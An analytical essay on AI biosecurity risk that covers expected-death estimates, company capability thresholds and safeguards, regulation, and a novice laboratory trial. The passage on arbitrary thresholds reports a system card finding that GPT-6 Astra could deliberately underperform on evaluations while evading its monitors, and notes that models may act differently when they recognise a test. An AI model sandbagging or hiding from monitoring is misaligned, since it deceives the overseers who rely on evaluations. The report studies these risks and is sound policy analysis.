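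The expected death toll is proportional to Righetti's rates of willingness. If all of those rates are ten times too high, the estimate falls from 14,000 deaths a year to 1,400, and if they are ten times too low, it rises to 140,000.

Defenders of the estimate correctly point out that AI still raises the risk sevenfold even if all the rates are ten times too high. This is important, but it only helps with questions about proportions. A company deciding whether a filter is worth $2 billion a year needs an absolute number of deaths. Governments may be able to narrow the range, since their security agencies know of plots that never became public.

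### Why attacks are rare, and what interest there has been

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why so few people use biological weapons. By Olvera's count, the 2001 anthrax letters were the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

Part of the explanation is that biological weapons are hard to make. The practitioners also consider them bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can't vaccinate supporters beforehand without revealing the plan. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI makes those alternatives easier too, so it may do little to make a virus the more attractive choice, a point that estimates of AI risk often miss.

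The behaviour of terrorist groups fits this account. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, because contagion would have threatened their own side.

The practitioners' argument is convincing for people with aims beyond killing, but weaker for someone who wants as many deaths as possible, to whom an uncontrollable weapon would clearly appeal. Righetti mentions doomsday cults and people who believe that humanity should not exist, and notes that a lone attacker has few allies to protect. Such people are extremely rare, but the estimate already accounts for that. A rate of 0.03 per million means that about one graduate in 33 million tries in a given year. The practitioners' reasons therefore support a low rate but do not show that Righetti's is too high.

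Olvera also thinks that advocacy organisations have an incentive to dwell on worst cases, while the people who know most work in laboratories and government and rarely write publicly. That may be true, but if these experts rarely write publicly, outsiders have few ways to check what they believe.

Anthropic's September disclosure is the best recent evidence that somebody is interested in using AI for dangerous biology. The company describes five cases, including the two above. In a third, a reseller's customer used one of the company's stronger models to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how a family of dangerous viruses evades the immune system. The last two involved designing toxins and venoms, mostly for stated medical purposes. In one of them, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

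These cases are very weak evidence about lone attackers. The people involved were working scientists, several with links to states. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Righetti's estimate covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, so the disclosure is no reason to raise the estimate's willingness rates. The disclosure does support Righetti's remark that the estimate may be a lower bound on the total biological risk, because it excludes state programmes.

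AI companies could still use their records of what people ask for, which most researchers do not see, to make the willingness figures less of a guess. But Anthropic says that users who openly declare bad intentions tend to be unsophisticated, while capable people can make a harmful project look like medicine. A count of users who make openly malicious requests would therefore include many who could never carry out an attack and miss some who could.

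### Are the threat models speculative?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence for two threat models, or accounts of who would attack, how they would do it and where AI would help. In the first, a language model helps an attacker find information and plan. In the second, a biological design tool helps an attacker create something more harmful than what already exists. The researchers concluded that the research was at an early stage and often speculative, and that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

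Their review of experiments on language models is short because there were only four. The first, with about a dozen students, reported that chatbots could make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND Corporation study of 45 people included such a group and found no significant difference between the groups' attack plans. OpenAI's larger experiment, which Walsh later used, found no significant difference either. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without fully describing its method. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, took part in three of the four experiments, so they were less independent than they appeared.

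The findings about AI ability were out of date once o3 matched the virologists in 2025. Anthropic says its 2025 models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. Even in 2024 the results were weaker evidence of safety than they might seem, because an experiment with 45 people can easily miss a real but modest effect.

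The structural criticism has held up better. Like Pannu and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues point out that information is only an early step in a long chain. At the time, they knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the later steps, so they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain instead of testing only a model's knowledge.

Sceptics who object that test scores ignore the rest of the chain are in a slightly awkward position, because they are asking for something very like Righetti's estimate, which analyses the whole chain.

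Breaking the risk into a chain of steps doesn't make the individual steps any less uncertain. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with university biology departments, removed people without the right skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000, with more in industry. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute started with a larger group but narrowed it further, to about 1,000 people in universities with the necessary access. He then accounted for a laboratory step he considers very difficult, which reduced his estimate to 40 to 70.

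The two results differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. The experts disagreed mainly about how hard that one step is and whether anyone would notice a person working in the laboratory at night. Researchers could investigate both questions, and it would have been hard to see how much depended on them without writing out the chain. The method is therefore a good way to find out what to study next, but someone who wants to know the size of the risk today still has to choose between Sharkey's result and Montague's.

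### When a number outgrows its evidence

People tend to trust a claim about risk more when it includes a number. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because most familiar probabilities come from a sound method, so readers assume that any probability does. They insist that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves".

Righetti's main estimate is a good test of this worry because Righetti carefully reports the uncertainty. The AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year to the baseline. At about $8.75 million per death, that is roughly $100 billion in harm, which Righetti notes would meet OpenAI's $100 billion threshold for severe harm. A reader could easily conclude that the scenario meets the threshold.

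The 90% interval around the 14,000 total runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, or about $10 billion to $2.7 trillion when valued in the same way. Righetti also asked six experts and five superforecasters to review the model and give their own figures. Their medians rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, which Righetti fairly describes as similar. But an increase of 6,000 deaths is worth only about $52 billion, so the reviewers' medians fall on the other side of OpenAI's limit. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether a scenario lies above or below a sharp limit, even if they are close to one another by the standards of the subject.

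Qualifications also get lost outside technical reports, whether or not the claim includes a number. Anthropic wrote that scientists had used its models in ways that "could support" the development of biological weapons. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, kept the company's statement that it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. A figure such as 14,000 deaths a year is even easier to repeat without its interval.

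Governments that rely on these estimates also face an objection about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting open AI models, based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is weaker against a company that adds a filter to its own product, but only governments could impose the full set of safeguards that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected to work so well.

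The best answer is to publish the reasoning along with the number, so that people can reject one assumption without having to accept or dismiss the whole estimate. Righetti does this, and offers an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own figures. But newspapers and ministers can still quote only the headline number.

### Does every decision imply a number anyway?

Supporters of estimates often reply that nobody can avoid making them. They argue that a company that rejects a filter has implicitly judged the risk too small to justify the cost, and that it would do better to say how small it thinks the risk is.

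The invented company from earlier shows why this argument is partly right. At $10 million per death, its $2 billion filter has to prevent 200 deaths a year to justify its cost. Since the filter stops three-quarters of the deaths that the model would add, the model would have to add at least 267 a year without it. A manager who calls the risk unknowable and rejects the filter is acting as though the true figure were below 267, so declining to estimate the risk doesn't make the choice neutral. A sceptic who thinks the numbers are too weak to justify a restriction also can't cite that weakness as evidence that the restriction is unnecessary.

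The manager can also use the break-even figure of 267 without believing anyone's estimate, because deciding whether AI would add more deaths than that each year is much easier than deciding how many it would add. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 added deaths a year. The filter would still be worth its cost if that were forty times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high. It would easily be worth its cost if willingness among graduates were as low as past weapons cases suggest, which is a third of the rate Righetti chose. It would not be if willingness were near the bottom of the belief-based range.

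The reply is wrong to treat the implied number as a reason to trust an explicit one. The manager acted as though the figure were below 267, but that provides no information about terrorists, and writing the figure down doesn't add any. The manager may also have refused the filter for other reasons, such as a promise to customers or a legal duty, in which case the decision doesn't even reveal an opinion about the risk.

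Sometimes a ranking is enough. Suppose the company can afford only one of three safeguards that cost about the same and work against the same attackers, and it needs to know which would prevent the most deaths. Willingness to attack is the least well known factor, but it multiplies the benefit of all three equally, so it doesn't affect the order. Publishing three death tolls would add nothing useful, and people could misquote them. However, a ranking can't show whether even the best of the three is worth its price, and the 267 matters for that question.

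A range is better than a single estimate when the people a policy would burden don't accept the estimate. A government that wants to forbid the open release of a model can check whether the ban would be worthwhile at both the low and high ends of the plausible risk. If it would, people who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred can still agree about the ban. If the answer changes within that range, a single central figure would hide what they disagree about, and the government should say which assumption changes the answer and why it chose the value it did.

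## The case for deciding by capability thresholds and remaining risk

The manager with the $2 billion filter needed to know only whether the model would add more than 267 deaths a year. A company could answer that question once, in advance, and turn the answer into a rule to switch the filter on if tests show that a model helps novices with laboratory virology. It would not have to estimate deaths again for each new model.

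The largest AI companies take roughly this approach. They set a capability threshold and prepare safeguards for it. They apply the safeguards when a model crosses the threshold, or when they can't rule out that it has, and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it compared in 2025.

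The main attraction of capability thresholds is that a company can test a model's capabilities but can't find out how many people would try to start an epidemic. A company that commits to thresholds before it has a product to sell will also find it harder to justify skipping an expensive safeguard. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they also warn that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety.

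A company can build in that margin by acting whenever it can't rule out danger, but doing so costs money. Suppose the invented company isn't sure whether its model is dangerous. Its $2 billion filter prevents $3 billion of harm a year if the model is dangerous and nothing if it isn't, so the filter is worth having only if the chance of danger is above two in three. If a dangerous model would instead add 12,000 deaths a year, as in Righetti's central estimate, the filter would prevent about $90 billion of harm and be worth having if the chance of danger were just over 2%. Anyone who recommends acting on a slight suspicion is therefore assuming that the possible harm is far larger than the cost of the safeguard, and that assumption is a rough pre-mitigation estimate.

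### How OpenAI rates its models

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same parameters as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra. To compensate for the looser refusals, OpenAI supplies the model only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose and control which staff have access.

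The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, slightly below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. Because safety training can hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk. This was a pre-mitigation estimate of the model's knowledge and did not include an estimate of deaths.

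The ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 scorecard. The company's procedure for a new model has four main steps:

1. Test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. Compare the scores with marks set in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs these and any other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
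3. List the ways in which severe harm could come about, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether they work and how well they have to work.
4. Assess the residual risk. The committee recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does economic damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't specify how unlikely such harm must be for safeguards to count as sufficient. This is the biggest practical difference from the approach of Murray and colleagues, who want companies to compare an estimate with a limit set in advance.

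In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for the first time, in cybersecurity, and still linked to the framework's April 2025 update. Notebookcheck reports that Astra's biological and chemical rating stayed at High.

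### A High rating without definitive evidence

OpenAI first applied its precautionary rule to biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology and activated the matching safeguards. It had already announced that it expected upcoming models to reach that level.

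OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August 2025, and all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, in 2026. It had clearer evidence for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the predecessor of the October 2026 model, and reported that the biological tests had met the High threshold but not the Critical one.

This sequence is a fair argument for precaution. OpenAI already had safeguards in use when clearer evidence arrived, although that evidence doesn't prove that ChatGPT agent was dangerous. A company that waited for a firm estimate of added deaths before adding safeguards would probably still not have them.

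### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.2 by April. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2. Anterola and colleagues set the companies' definitions side by side, and in outline they are:

| Company and version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without people |
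| Anthropic, April 2026 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | CB-2: significant help for, say, an expert-backed team, with potential damage far beyond Covid-19 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling argument that a model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic makes that argument in each model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release. The policy no longer specifies which test results would show that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

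Anthropic has acknowledged that the wording of its capability thresholds works poorly. In its April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even CB-1, though it kept the CB-1 safeguards in place. It also said that many existing models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading of CB-2. Anthropic rejected that reading because it didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

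Two months later, Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. These judgements are compatible because CB-2 requires both significant help and potential damage far beyond that of Covid-19. But the CB-2 judgement is a pre-mitigation judgement about a very large risk, and Anthropic made it without a number. An outsider can't tell whether the company thinks the model adds a one in 1,000 or a one in a million chance of such a catastrophe, or whether it would consider either acceptable.

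The number couldn't have come from Righetti's estimate, because that estimate leaves out attacks directed by states or terrorist organisations, the attackers most likely to be well resourced. Supporters of thresholds can reasonably say that a judgement in words was the best anyone could do. Critics can still object that Anthropic alone decided what the words meant.

### The estimate inside the Opus 4 threshold

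Anthropic had earlier come much closer to putting a number on its threshold. For the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025, it ran a trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic had calculated that an improvement of five times or more would mean significant additional risk, and that one of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

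The people with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. That ratio was just inside the acceptable range, and would have been outside it if the internet group had averaged 22%. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which included classifiers to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

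Nobody can call a multiple acceptable without some idea of the baseline deaths it multiplies, so using the multiples doesn't remove the need to estimate deaths. If the number of attempts and the harm from each success stay the same, making success 2.8 times as likely makes expected deaths 2.8 times as high. That adds 180 deaths a year to the invented company's baseline of 100, and 3,600 to Righetti's baseline of 2,000. Making success five times as likely adds 8,000 to Righetti's baseline.

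These totals aren't Anthropic's, and they probably overstate the effect of a 2.8-fold improvement in the trial. A better plan on paper raises the chance of success by less than its score suggests, and AI wouldn't help every attacker equally. But anyone who accepts a 2.8-fold improvement and rejects a fivefold one has taken some view on these questions. That view would be easier to criticise if Anthropic published its full calculation, including its assumptions about attackers.

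The limit also varies with the trial. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 later improved people's raw scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.97, just short of the limit of two that Anthropic had set beforehand. They report a factor of 1.82 for Opus 4 on the same kind of score. Opus 4.6 then did slightly worse than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so both the apparent rise toward the limit and the later drop could be noise.

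Google DeepMind's threshold explicitly refers to "additional expected harm", so a strict reading would require something like Righetti's calculation. In November 2025 the company judged that its Gemini 3 Pro model hadn't reached the threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out, when discussing cybersecurity, that a model could meet OpenAI's definition of High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The biological definitions differ in the same way, since a model might help novices a great deal but add little expected harm if hardly any of them wanted to attack.

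### What governments ask for

The companies adopted thresholds partly because governments asked for them. According to Raman and colleagues, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That commitment covers the risk before safeguards and the adequacy of the safeguards, and later official documents have kept both.

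The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including risks from chemical and biological weapons. They also agree to define risk tiers by what models can do, and to release a model only if they find the risk acceptable with safeguards in place. They may express the estimate in numbers or words, so a company could sign the code without estimating expected deaths.

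California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its mitigations before deployment. The law defines an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is a far lower bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, as Anterola and colleagues note, the state can penalise a developer only for breaking its own framework. A company with a vague threshold therefore faces little risk of a penalty under that part of the law.

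The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued voluntary draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. It advises developers to anticipate, before building a model, how people might misuse it, to measure that risk, and to make sure it is under control before release. The guidance covers risk both before and after safeguards.

None of the three requires a figure for expected deaths, and officials could hardly demand one from companies when specialists' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. But all three call for developers to consider risk both before and after safeguards. This gives some support to the case for pre-mitigation estimates, though not to any particular method of making them.

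### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

OpenAI's High threshold refers to helping "novices" create known threats. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose ten novices a year try to start an epidemic, and each one who gets through the laboratory work succeeds. A model would lead to one epidemic in a thousand years if it enabled 0.01% of them, and ten a year if it enabled them all. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by specifying 10% or 50% of non-experts in its scenarios.

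Small details of a test can also decide the result. Infobae reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, it lowered one of Astra's published biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because the evaluator had let Astra, but not the comparison models, search the web. A change of that size would have raised GPT-Rosalind-6's unadjusted score above the 80% mark.

A model might even underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Anterola and colleagues suspect a milder effect in the Opus 4.6 result, since a model that recognises a trial may behave differently in it. OpenAI's framework allows for this by treating any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

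Companies can also rewrite a threshold just as their models reach it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they are revising or will probably revise theirs. They have decent reasons, since the old wording was unclear or out of date, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or weakening it. A company that changes a threshold would help by also saying what the old one would have required of its current models.

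An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour works even though driving at 31 is not much more dangerous. But the threshold has to be in roughly the right place, and a capability test can't show where that is. Raman and colleagues similarly say that capability thresholds implicitly encode a tolerance for risk.

Koessler and colleagues, whose 2024 recommendations Anterola and colleagues follow, suggest that companies use risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and then use the thresholds to make decisions about particular models. This seems sensible, because a twofold error in the estimate would shift a threshold slightly instead of reversing a decision about a model that is ready for release. A hundredfold error would still put the threshold in the wrong place, so this approach weakens the sceptics' objection but does not resolve it.

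### How well do the safeguards work?

Release decisions depend on the risk that remains after safeguards, which is very sensitive to how often the safeguards fail. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 400 expected deaths a year, and its developer believes that safeguards prevent 99% of them. The model would still add four expected deaths a year. If the safeguards really prevent 90%, it would add 40, ten times as many, even though the number of deaths prevented falls only from 396 to 360.

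So a company can be fairly sure that a safeguard is worth having and still be badly wrong about whether the model is safe to release. The example also shows that residual risk is the pre-mitigation risk multiplied by the share that the safeguards fail to prevent. A company that calls the residual risk acceptable without estimating the pre-mitigation risk must believe either that its safeguards are almost perfect or that the pre-mitigation risk wasn't very high.

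OpenAI's framework describes three claims that a developer might make about protection against malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitors catch misuse before it does unacceptable harm, or the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI has tested the refusals fairly hard. For the Astra card, it attacked the model with prompts designed to defeat its predecessors, including some on biological risks. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused at high rates. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the public version, so the results cover one layer of protection and probably understate how well the public version is protected overall.

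Outside testers often measure what a model can do without its safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biological requests, and the testers found the model highly capable on all of their biology benchmarks. This is the right way to measure the danger before safeguards, but it does not show how much the filters would have stopped.

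Claims about vetting are the hardest to check. Anterola and colleagues say an auditor would need to know how often the process admits the wrong people, how often users get around the monitoring and how often someone takes over an approved account. They warn that much of this information may not be public. The platform operator Anthropic banned was back within days, which suggests that the failure rate isn't negligible. Reliable vetting matters a good deal for GPT-Rosalind-6 because it has to make up for the model's looser refusals. OpenAI's framework provides for outside stress tests of safeguards, but only when the company considers them warranted and good testers are available.

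The commentary on OpenAI's rewrite expresses less concern about models that stay on a company's own servers. It predicts that people will notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs, and that the company can then withdraw the model. This is a good argument about fraud or minor hacking, where early cases do limited damage, but a much weaker one about epidemics, because the first successful misuse could be catastrophic.

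### When rivals release similar models

OpenAI's leaders may also relax safeguards because of what other companies do. Under the 2025 framework, if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- Lowering the requirements must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
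- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up.

The reasoning behind the clause is sound but incomplete. The invented company's filter was no longer worth keeping once a rival had released an open-weight model. A company that ignored its rivals would keep paying for a safeguard and delaying medical research for a much smaller benefit.

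Marginal risk correctly measures what one company can achieve alone, but it is a misleading guide to what several companies should do together. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one of them. Without safeguards on either model, the added risk is 400 deaths a year. Each company can truthfully say that its own filter would prevent no deaths while the other's model is unprotected, yet filters on both models might prevent as many as 300.

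Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose each company accepts up to 50 extra expected deaths a year over whatever risk already exists, and five companies in turn release models that each add 40. Every release is within the limit, but together they add 200 expected deaths a year. A limit of 50 on the total increase would have stopped the second release.

OpenAI's conditions address this only in part. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would meet it. The bar on meaningfully increasing the overall risk looks stronger, but it is easiest to meet when an unprotected model is already widely available, because removing the safeguards from a similar model may well add little risk. Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, since it gives governments and other companies a chance to respond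 before the lower standard becomes normal.

OpenAI's framework has a better protection in its definition of High capability, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. A model that gives novices a great deal of help therefore still counts as High even if ten rivals offer the same help. The fixed date keeps the threshold from rising, but the marginal-risk clause still allows weaker safeguards once a model reaches it.

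A company could use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and the current state of the market to decide which safeguards would still reduce risk. It would have to report both figures so that readers don't mistake a small marginal risk for a small total risk. No company can solve the problem of the two unprotected models alone. Google DeepMind concedes that its framework will reduce risk to society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds for this reason, but haven't been able to set one for biology.

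## Whether the estimates overstate or understate what AI adds

Estimates of expected deaths and capability thresholds both depend on a judgement about how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Until recently, the evidence for that judgement came mostly from written tests, because the few hands-on studies were short or very small. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger hands-on study, in which AI helped less than most forecasters had expected.

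### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so the trial came close to measuring AI help before mitigation. Nobody taught the participants any techniques. They received a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it and which of the materials in stock they needed. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

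The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 participants with only the internet completed all three, compared with four of the 77 with AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
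| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result.

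Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completion of all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

Some other results also suggest that AI helped, though. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Their success rate at that task was also higher, and the difference was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Most likely, AI helped novices modestly, getting more of them started but rarely enabling them to finish.

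(The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped to fund the trial and advised on its design. A null result suits its members, but the researchers had registered their main measure before the work began, and the funders had no authority over how they ran it.)

### Does the trial rule out a ten-point rise?

Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, estimated 14,000 expected deaths a year if AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus by ten percentage points. Righetti never claimed that the models of 2025 had caused such a rise, but the trial gives some idea of whether they had.

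In the trial, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +6 points for the difference, but it is unreliable with only four successes in one group and five in the other, because it assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. Newcombe's method, which calculates a range for each group and then combines them, is more reliable with small counts and gives about −10 to +7. Another common correction, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, gives about −9 to +7.

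All three ranges exclude a ten-point rise, but not by a wide margin, and a 99% interval by Newcombe's method just reaches ten. The models of mid-2025 therefore very probably did not raise novices' success at these tasks by as much as the scenario assumes, but only nine people succeeded, which is too few to be certain.

An analyst can also put the trial's result into Righetti's model. If AI makes laboratory success 1.32 times as likely for everybody and changes nothing else, expected deaths rise in proportion, from the baseline of 2,000 a year to 2,640. AI then adds 640 deaths a year instead of 12,000. Across the trial's credible interval, the change ranges from 620 fewer deaths a year to 2,700 more.

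This calculation is rough because it applies a figure for novices to people with doctorates and assumes that AI doesn't lead anyone new to attempt an attack. Even so, the top of the range is less than a quarter of what the scenario adds. The hypothetical company from earlier, whose filter is justified if the model adds at least 267 deaths a year, would still want the filter at 640 deaths a year, but not near the bottom of the range.

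### How the scenario's trial differs

Righetti defines the ten-point rise by a trial that nobody has run, and it differs from Active Site's in three ways.

The scenario's participants would all have science or engineering degrees, whereas Active Site's were mostly still studying, and 18% came from the humanities or other non-science subjects. The scenario's participants would have three months, while Active Site's had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no homework allowed. They would also have to take a single virus from start to finish. Active Site split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and used a virus that it says is generally considered easier to build than the one in the scenario.

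More time and better-prepared people would probably raise success rates, while a harder virus would lower them. The effect of either change on AI's contribution is less clear. If the work is so hard that almost everyone fails even with AI, then AI cannot raise the success rate by ten points. But a longer and more complicated project also goes wrong more often, which gives a good adviser more chances to help. The trial therefore rules out the scenario's ten-point rise for mid-2025 models on Active Site's tasks, but only makes it less likely on the scenario's own tasks.

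Active Site also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. This doesn't bias the comparison with Righetti, who accounts for those obstacles in a separate factor. But it does mean that the 6.6% isn't an estimate of the share of novices who could build a virus at home.

### What forecasters had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Nearly all of them overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI.

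| Median prediction for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters, who came closest, and the virologists, who did worst. However, the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

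The virologists were mostly wrong about people. They thought that nearly a third of novices would manage the work with only the internet, perhaps because they have long since forgotten finding it difficult. On what AI would add they did rather well. Their medians imply that it makes success about 1.3 times as likely, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues' pooled model later estimated, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. (Dividing one median by another is crude, so this may be luck.)

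The institute had also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, it told them the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

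This is evidence that forecasts made before the trial, including those in the institute's 2025 study, were somewhat too high, but it is modest because most forecasters saw no reason to lower theirs. The forecasters had also disagreed widely at first. A quarter of the original sample put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Their estimates were closer together in the second round, but by then they had seen both the trial's results and one another's answers, and either could have narrowed the spread.

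### Why a fivefold uplift only doubled the forecast

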